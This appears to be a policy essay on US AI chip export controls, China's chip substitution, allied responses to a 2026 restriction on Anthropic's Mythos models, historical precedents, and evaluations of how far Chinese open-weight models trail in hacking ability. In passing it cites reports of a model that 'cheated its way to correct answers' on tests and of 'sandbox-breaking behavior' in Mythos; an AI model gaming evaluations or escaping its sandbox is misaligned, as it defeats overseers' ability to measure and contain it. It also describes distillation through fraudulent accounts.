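For most of 2026, the American government was willing to let Nvidia sell a strong chip in China, but the Chinese government held back the buyers. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had already told investors that large orders had "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025).

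In the first week of January 2026, Beijing asked some technology companies to stop ordering H200s, according to Reuters' *China Tells Tech Firms to Halt Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance had each been ready to order more than 200,000. Within days, officials told companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), officials wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers while keeping room to change course. They also considered requiring every H200 buyer to purchase some Chinese chips.

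Six months later the government told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could now buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). That was less than half of what the companies had asked for (Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 200,000 H200s would bring in $6 billion, about 6% of Nvidia's revenue for one quarter. Nvidia's August forecast did not include this revenue.

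Lifting the American controls would recover only part of the lost revenue that critics blame on them, because the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

The critics reply that the controls created that preference. CSIS rejected this in a 2024 report, summarised by Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024), saying that the argument treats Chinese strategy as a reaction to American decisions. In CSIS's analogy, if the United States offered to sell China its best nuclear submarines, China would buy them, take them apart and build its own. The timing partly supports CSIS, because China's state investment in chips began before the October 2022 controls. The $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024 was the third round of such investment in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*.

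But the controls probably made substitution faster. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the American lists formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than similar unlisted companies did. Their number of suppliers did not fall significantly, which suggests that they replaced the American suppliers they lost. Meanwhile, American companies were failing to replace their Chinese customers. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes a second study, which concluded that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Most companies in both studies were in industries where a Chinese substitute was easier to make than an advanced AI chip.

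### What China's own chips can do

Chinese companies are moving more of their spending on AI chips from Nvidia to local suppliers (Li, 2026). The Decoder reports that Huawei and others can make chips for running finished models (inference), but not yet chips good enough for training large ones. Training demands more of both the chips and the connections between them, because thousands of chips must work on one job for weeks.

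China's wider chip industry also falls far short of domestic demand. According to ITIF, Chinese chip companies earned $28 billion worldwide in 2024, while buyers in China spent $151 billion on chips. Even if the companies had sold everything at home, they would have met less than a fifth of that demand. These totals are two years old and cover every kind of chip, so they are a better guide to the overall gap than to the gap in AI chips.

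American controls on chip-making equipment are meant to keep that gap open, but their early results show why it is hard for one country to enforce such rules alone. Chinese companies that lost access to American equipment bought more lithography machines from ASML, and the Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later, under American pressure. More generally, Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies earned more after the listings, especially those in countries allied with the United States.

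Chinese buyers' choices may be the clearest sign of how good Chinese chips are. The companies that asked for more than 400,000 H200s already had access to Huawei's chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports analysts' view that Beijing allowed the July purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". A government that wants to protect its chipmakers would have little reason to let in a rival's chips if domestic ones were good enough.

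### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have also obtained restricted chips without permission. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, though nobody can measure smuggling directly and the estimate comes from one company's data. A modern AI chip draws about 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would mean roughly 750,000 to a million chips. That is several times the number of H200s that Beijing was ready to let companies buy in July. The estimated power draw also exceeds the one gigawatt of Nvidia capacity that Anthropic initially agreed to use in November 2025.

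Intermediaries in third countries seem to handle much of the trade. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets, which helps explain why both are on the November list. American officials are also looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud operator with $12 billion of reported deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make companies verify that their chips are still where they should be. Nvidia has started to require its official partners to join its own tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

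Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and, until November, largely tolerated. Tom's Hardware reports allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance preferred to train models in Southeast Asia, and that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was apparently trying to arrange something similar in Europe. Nvidia tried to limit the practice before the government did, telling cloud companies in early November to earn at least 51% of their revenue from outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026).

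These routes matter for judging the controls, because any study of Chinese AI since 2022 measures the effect of controls that let many chips through. If a study finds little effect, that could mean that denying chips does little, or only that the United States didn't deny very many.

### Did the controls slow Chinese models?

People who argue that chip controls did not hold back Chinese laboratories usually cite DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models performed close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Chatham House credits better use of memory and training on synthetic data (data generated by other models), and concludes that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the limits more than they are being held back by them.

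But according to Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek trained those models on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, and not on Chinese chips. The case shows that clever engineering can do a great deal with slightly weaker American chips, and that the first version of the controls had a large gap. It can't show what DeepSeek would have done without Nvidia chips. The Decoder also mentions reports that the company smuggled Nvidia chips on a massive scale, which, if true, would make the case even weaker evidence on that question.

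To look for wider effects on Chinese AI, Jin and colleagues counted forks of projects related to language models. A fork is a copy of a public software project that a developer makes to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among projects linked to China and 0.012 among those linked to the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that use less compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of a model for each new task.

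These patterns fit the idea that scarce chips pushed Chinese developers towards open models and efficient methods. The resulting models have since gained many users abroad. But the study's design does little to separate the effect of the controls from other changes in those years. Interest in language models grew rapidly worldwide after 2022, and the Chinese government had been promoting open-source software since at least 2015. The authors describe an association and do not claim that the controls caused the change.

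I think the evidence shows that the controls made Chinese training runs smaller and more expensive but did not stop Chinese developers from competing. Chatham House, which is sceptical of the controls, accepts that they limit Chinese companies' compute, and the largest Chinese training run is still well short of the 10^26 operations in the American and Chinese rules. The shortfall in compute does not by itself determine how many months behind Chinese models are, because efficient methods can make up for some of it.

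The November rule will be a stricter test because it closes the legal route to large blocks of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run finished models in data centres abroad. They would then use the strongest chips they can get at home for training, which needs them most, but they would depend more on the H200s Beijing lets them buy and on smuggled chips.

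## How foreign customers and allied governments respond

By 2026 the Chinese government was steering its companies away from Nvidia even when American rules allowed the sale. Allied governments had no similar objection to American suppliers, but the June order applied to companies in Toronto as well as Beijing. Allied governments and businesses then had to decide how much to keep relying on models that American officials could switch off.

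### Why a chokepoint loses customers

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that money, goods and information tend to flow through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and with domestic laws and agencies capable of using it, can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). In 2019 they judged that the US government and its allies could cut banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers, but they saw no comparable means of making American internet companies cut off other countries. The June 2026 order suggests that the US government has since found such a means for AI models, although the order rests on a legal theory that no court has tested.

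A chokepoint loses some of its power when a government uses it. Farrell and Newman argue that countries stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs, and a cutoff makes the costs look higher. After the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains, for example, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman expected faster change if allies began to leave, because allies rely on these networks far more than China or Russia do and could credibly build their own.

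Suppose an American model earns a foreign company $1 million a year more than the best alternative, and a cutoff would cost the company $3 million. It should switch to the alternative only if it expects a cutoff more often than once every three years. But if it can keep a second model ready for $100,000 a year, and this would reduce the cost of a cutoff to $500,000, the backup is worth paying for once the yearly chance of a cutoff exceeds 4%. With the backup, the company should stay with the American model even if it expects a cutoff every year.

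With numbers like these, a cutoff leads many customers to hedge but few to leave. More would leave if the alternative were nearly as good. If the American model earns a customer only $100,000 a year more than the alternative, a 4% chance of a cutoff is enough reason to switch.

Farrell and Newman note that some markets have no chokepoint. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any one government to cut off supply. Everyday programming may be closer to oil than to SWIFT, since Hua found that developers who lost Fable 5 worked about as well with an older model. Finding and exploiting software flaws is closer to SWIFT, because the best models were far ahead of the rest. The customers who would lose most from a cutoff would therefore find it hardest to switch suppliers, which may be why allied governments spent the summer asking for more access to Mythos.

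### Macron's warning

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Macron welcomed the fact that American officials saw the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He said sharing Mythos more widely was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

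Other European politicians used the order to argue for policies they already supported. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call", according to Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, wanted to reserve Europe's data and market for European technology first, Marta Granados Hernández wrote for CEPA. The order also strengthened the case for a package the Commission had already presented to reduce reliance on American cloud services, chips and models.

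These governments acted more cautiously than they spoke. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commission was also asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, in the meantime. A.J. Bhadelia, who runs government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and build around them where they couldn't. This hedging is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic.

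### Trusted partners and allied tiers

At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners" outside the United States, which could be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models, mainly to build defences against rivals such as China. Officials discussed it chiefly with Lutnick (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*). Granados Hernández describes the scheme as Lutnick's own pitch. She warns that it would make access a privilege that Washington could withdraw at will, and that allies would compete for a place on the list.

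Allied governments and analysts have proposed several versions:

- **A list of countries.** The British government was reportedly lobbying for one, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, which wants trusted allies to get the most powerful models first.
- **A list of users.** The centre's alternative would limit the strongest models to national security agencies and vetted organisations that use them for defence.
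- **A guarantee.** Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate standing assurances like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies.

Only a guarantee of access would address Macron's complaint, because a government that lists who has access could later remove names from the list. American officials have a reason to refuse a guarantee, since it would limit their strategic control. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios he wanted partners to help set the standards they would have to follow, which would be a compromise between a list and a guarantee.

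Even the closest allies had already been waiting for access. Australia got Mythos Preview two months late, according to the Sydney centre. The European Commission was still asking for Mythos in early July, although Anthropic had earlier planned to give it to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios.

By September, access for allies had narrowed again. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, no organisation outside the United States could use it. American companies were also unsure how to get access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes strong demand for places in the White House's own trusted-partner programme and confusion about it.

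### The British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new frontier models for dangerous abilities, usually before release and with developers' voluntary cooperation. It helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5 before the June launch, but Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

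Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint, a senior official said that the companies were American and that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

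The institute kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This is consistent with the account of the official, who described an order of testing rather than a permanent ban. But a tester that gets a model late has less time to find a flaw before release, and American officials lose a second opinion on the safeguards that worried them in June.

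The White House reversed the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute then tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). Britain got its access back, as Anthropic's customers had in July, but no published rule stops US officials from making the same request again.

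### Did customers leave?

The best public data on which models developers choose comes from OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to models from many companies. Its customers can switch models quickly, so they should be among the first to react to a cutoff. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens, the fragments of text that models process. That share may not be a response to the June order.

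The timing does not support that reading. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported the same share in February, almost four months before the order. The rise had begun more than a year earlier. An OpenRouter study found that Chinese open-source models grew from 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025 (ARY News, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, 2025). By April 2026, *One year of OpenRouter* (CodeSOTA, 2026) put the Chinese share at 52% of tokens among the most-used entries, up from 15% a year before.

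Chinese models' share of usage fluctuated after June without a clear jump. In the week of 5 to 11 October, they received 48% of requests, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together (Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026)). In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models had then led for thirty weeks in a row, which means the run started at the beginning of May. A week later the listed Chinese models had 66%, based on the figures in etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026), largely because one DeepSeek model reached 100 trillion tokens. These counts measure different things, so small changes between them mean little.

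Price explains the rise better than worries about export controls do. Dong-A Ilbo reports that DeepSeek charges 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The consultancy Sinolytics found an even wider gap for output tokens, with DeepSeek V4 Flash at 28 cents per million and Opus 4.8 at $25. It also traced a weekly jump of about 150% in token volume to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia.

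Token counts also make the American companies look weaker than they are. In the week to 22 November, the three American models in the top nine processed about a sixth as many tokens as the six Chinese ones. They would have earned as much if their average price was about six times higher, which is well within the price gaps above, although Nvidia had been giving one of the three away. 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on programming, the platform's largest spending category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, took 10.1%.

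OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, and the investor Tunguz (2026), in *The thriving ecosystem of open models*, calls it useful but "not the whole AI economy". OpenRouter's figures leave out a bank that buys Claude through a cloud contract and a ministry that decides not to sign one. Such institutions have the most reason to fear a cutoff, but contracts and security reviews make them slow to move.

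James Lewis, a technology specialist writing for CEPA, says that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers, but he gives no figures. Better evidence would compare spending by foreign and American customers of the same company before and after June. If foreign customers cut their spending more, the cause would probably be fear of another order, since both groups faced the same prices. Without that comparison, it is fair to conclude that price moved customers towards Chinese models and the order gave some of them another reason to switch.

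### What buyers can use instead

A foreign buyer who wants protection from an American cutoff can choose among several open-weight models. The Chinese ones are the most popular. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has passed a billion downloads and forms the base of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Buyers who choose Chinese models keep their copies but depend on Beijing for the next version. Companies subject to American export law also take on legal risk when they work with these models.

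France's Mistral is the main choice for buyers who want neither an American nor a Chinese supplier. In the summer the National Law Review described it as the only laboratory outside the two countries that observers consistently called near-frontier, though its flagship at the time was not a frontier model. In late October Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to the Chinese models, but Ergo's buyers still depend on an American company for updates.

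Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so most users reach it through a hosting company, which a government can restrict. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise critical organisations to store the weights themselves and have enough hardware to run them. They also recommend using two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and regularly testing the switch from one to the other.

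American officials may also restrict the substitutes. In July, after reports that the government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association of small technology companies wrote to Lutnick on behalf of 179 founders and members to oppose the idea. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator ran most of their work on open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need open models as capable as the attackers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

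### What national programmes cost

A government can also pay for its own models. Kerry counts 46 countries that have put public money into about 135 such projects. Many of the biggest began well before June 2026, so they reflect an older worry about dependence.

| Programme | Planned or reported spending | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips, with export conditions |
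| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion, for 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology and the rules attached to it |
| European Union | A target of €200 billion, including four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Chips |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, plus a £500 million fund for domestic companies | The most capable models |

The figures in the table come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who relied on other organisations' estimates. They aren't directly comparable because some are targets and some include foreign investments, but they show how much money governments are prepared to commit. This spending gives governments little independence. About 70% of the projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

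Many national models also build on other developers' work. The Emirates built their K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for using components that others had trained. The Sydney centre finds that France, the Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have together spent billions without producing a model that matches the best American or Chinese ones.

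Catching up would cost far more than most governments can spend. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a frontier training run to cost over $1 billion by 2027 and estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries should settle for running open-weight models on domestic computers for government and essential services, which would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs only a few million dollars.

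A government that takes this advice can keep essential services running through a cutoff, but it still has to ask for access to the strongest hacking models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for a country as well resourced as Britain, the remaining exposure is mostly diplomatic.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Earlier American technology controls help show whether customers leave over the longer term. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, as a munition. Companies could generally export only weaker versions, often with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one such key in eight days with spare computers. Chicago Policy Review borrows the language of that period in predicting that the United States will sell allies "export-grade intelligence".

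Foreign developers filled the gap left by US controls on encryption exports. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. South Korea developed its own cipher, SEED, and its banks kept using it long after they could buy strong American products. Even so, most foreign users kept their American browsers and operating systems until the US government largely dropped the controls in January 2000, adding local encryption where they needed it.

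Encryption was easy to replace because the mathematics was public and a small team could write the software. Open weights spread just as easily, but someone has to train the model first. The encryption precedent therefore helps predict how a released model will spread, but it is a poor guide to whether foreign developers can produce the next one.

### GPS and Galileo

The US military used to deliberately degrade the free civilian signal of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, limiting civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. European governments nevertheless approved the development of their own system, Galileo, in March 2002, because they wanted a service that no foreign military controlled.

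Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after its approval. The EU set aside about €3.4 billion for satellite navigation from 2007 to 2013 and another €7 billion up to 2020. China and Russia also built or restored their own systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of all three at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that allies will duplicate a technology if they fear losing access to it, because no promise of access is fully credible.

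Phones now commonly use GPS and Galileo together, so the Europeans added a second supplier and kept the first. A satellite system can stay useful for decades, but a frontier model falls behind within months, so an alternative to today's Claude that took a government 14 years to build would be obsolete when it was finished.

### Satellites

The satellite case offers the strongest support for Farrell and Newman's prediction. After American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers. From March 1999, American manufacturers needed an arms licence to sell even a television satellite to an ally. The European manufacturer that is now Thales Alenia Space responded by designing satellites without controlled American parts, which it sold as exempt from the American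 rules. China launched one on a Chinese rocket in 2007.

The American aerospace industry's trade association estimated that the US share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The association was campaigning against the export controls on satellites, and its estimate starts four years before they took effect. European manufacturers were also improving, and demand for satellites collapsed with the telecoms bust after 2000. The controls probably account for only part of the decline, but they gave European companies a selling point that American ones could not match. A law signed in January 2013 allowed the government to relax them, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list in November 2014, more than 15 years after the controls took effect.

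Satellite buyers could leave American suppliers because a European company already made a product of similar quality. Buyers of frontier AI have no such supplier in an allied country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes their choice as one between American models they could lose at any time and slightly less advanced open models, largely Chinese. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicts that some countries will choose the Chinese models. American companies lost satellite sales to an ally, but they could lose AI sales to the rival that the controls were meant to hold back.

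## How long restrictions keep a capability from spreading

The Chinese models that foreign buyers can switch to also limit how long an American restriction can work. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, a company in Toronto and a hostile intelligence service can both use that capability without Washington's permission. Until then, the restriction keeps the capability from both of them, apart from leaks.

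### How evaluators measure lead time

Evaluators test an open model, find the closed model with the most similar results, and count the months between the two releases. If a closed model solved 60% of a set of tasks in January and no open model did so until June, the lead time at that level was five months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a version of this method adapted from exam statistics, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, then plots each model's ability against its release date.

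In April 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 14 times better odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so developers could not easily have trained on those. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another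 language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

### Estimates from June to December 2026

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released the next leading open model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lead of about six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February, only four months earlier.

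Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with a different method. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because a model may stall on a long attack through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind.

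In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

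The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on a simulated company network that an attacker must cross in 32 steps. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The institutes had reported that the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Even one success in ten could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success if each were independent. But a real company might notice the failed attempts, and the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

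Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). If it kept to that schedule, anyone could download the model less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

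The most important disagreement in this year's estimates is whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests and concluded that models with similar hacking skills had now arrived. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI's assessment broadly agreed with its conclusion. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in hacking, even counting models that only vetted users could reach.

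Two other evaluations found longer gaps. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking tests from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that closed models first reached that level in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

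These results may all be right. ExploitBench tests one demanding skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack, and GLM-5.3 seems to be unusually good at it. Multi-stage scenarios also test whether a model can plan and recover from mistakes. If so, the ability to write exploits at Mythos's level spread beyond the restrictions within five months, but the ability to attack whole networks at that level had not.

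| Open model | Evaluator | What it tested | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, AISI | Hacking benchmarks and short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
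| GLM-5.3 (August) | CAISI, as reported by Kumari | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Barry | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Irregular, as reported by Pogorelec | Attacks with several stages | About 8 months |

The gap may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, reports that Z.ai had allegedly postponed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips, and that American developers had made distillation harder. It suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. That is a forecast, but the newest scores also suggest a wider gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. A recent change to the index's methods had slightly lowered the Chinese models'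 scores.

Rankings also change with release dates. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after several American releases. The estimates in the table are for the day an open model comes out, when the gap is smallest. If open developers released a model every three months, each four months behind the frontier at release, the gap would reach seven months just before each new release.

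### How much of the delay comes from the restriction

Open developers would lag behind the leaders for some time even if the leaders sold their best models to everyone, because training a model takes skill, data and compute. A measured gap of five months therefore does not mean that a restriction caused five months of delay.

How long a restriction delays someone depends on what they want to do with the model. A criminal who only wants to use Mythos Preview would otherwise have bought a subscription on the day of release, so the restriction delays that person by the whole lead time. A rival developer who wants to build an equivalent loses only the chance to study and copy the hosted model's answers, which may delay the equivalent by weeks or by many months. No evaluation in the table separates this delay from the time the rival would have needed anyway.

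The measured lead also depends on the starting date. thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, counting from public releases and leaving out restricted models such as Mythos. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before showing it to anyone, its government may have had a lead two months longer than the published dates suggest.

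A month of lead time also matters more when models improve quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from 18 months earlier. At a constant growth rate, the number of steps would have doubled about every seven months. Attackers using an open model seven months behind the best closed one would then complete about half as many steps.

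### How access leaks

American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, but people there can use accounts opened by others or rent access from a reseller. Resellers often run proxy networks, which send requests through many accounts to hide their origin. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers.

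In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so volume alone would not have exposed most of the accounts.

Access through a resold account lasts only until the developer notices and closes the account, but capabilities gained through distillation are permanent. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

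The House Homeland Security Committee goes further and finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and that American companies also supply some of the data used to train Chinese models. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The agencies' statement is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, but it does not show how far behind the Chinese models would be without it.

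The evidence about individual models is weaker. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not answer a request for comment (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). Similar answers alone would not prove distillation, because the internet now contains a great deal of text from ChatGPT and Claude, and any developer who trains on web pages will pick some of it up.

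Limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations protected its most detailed hacking answers from distillation much better than a public release with safeguards would have, because rivals cannot train their models on answers they never receive. But if the model's hacking skill came from general improvements, as Anthropic says, a rival may still gain part of that skill by training on millions of ordinary programming answers from a public model.

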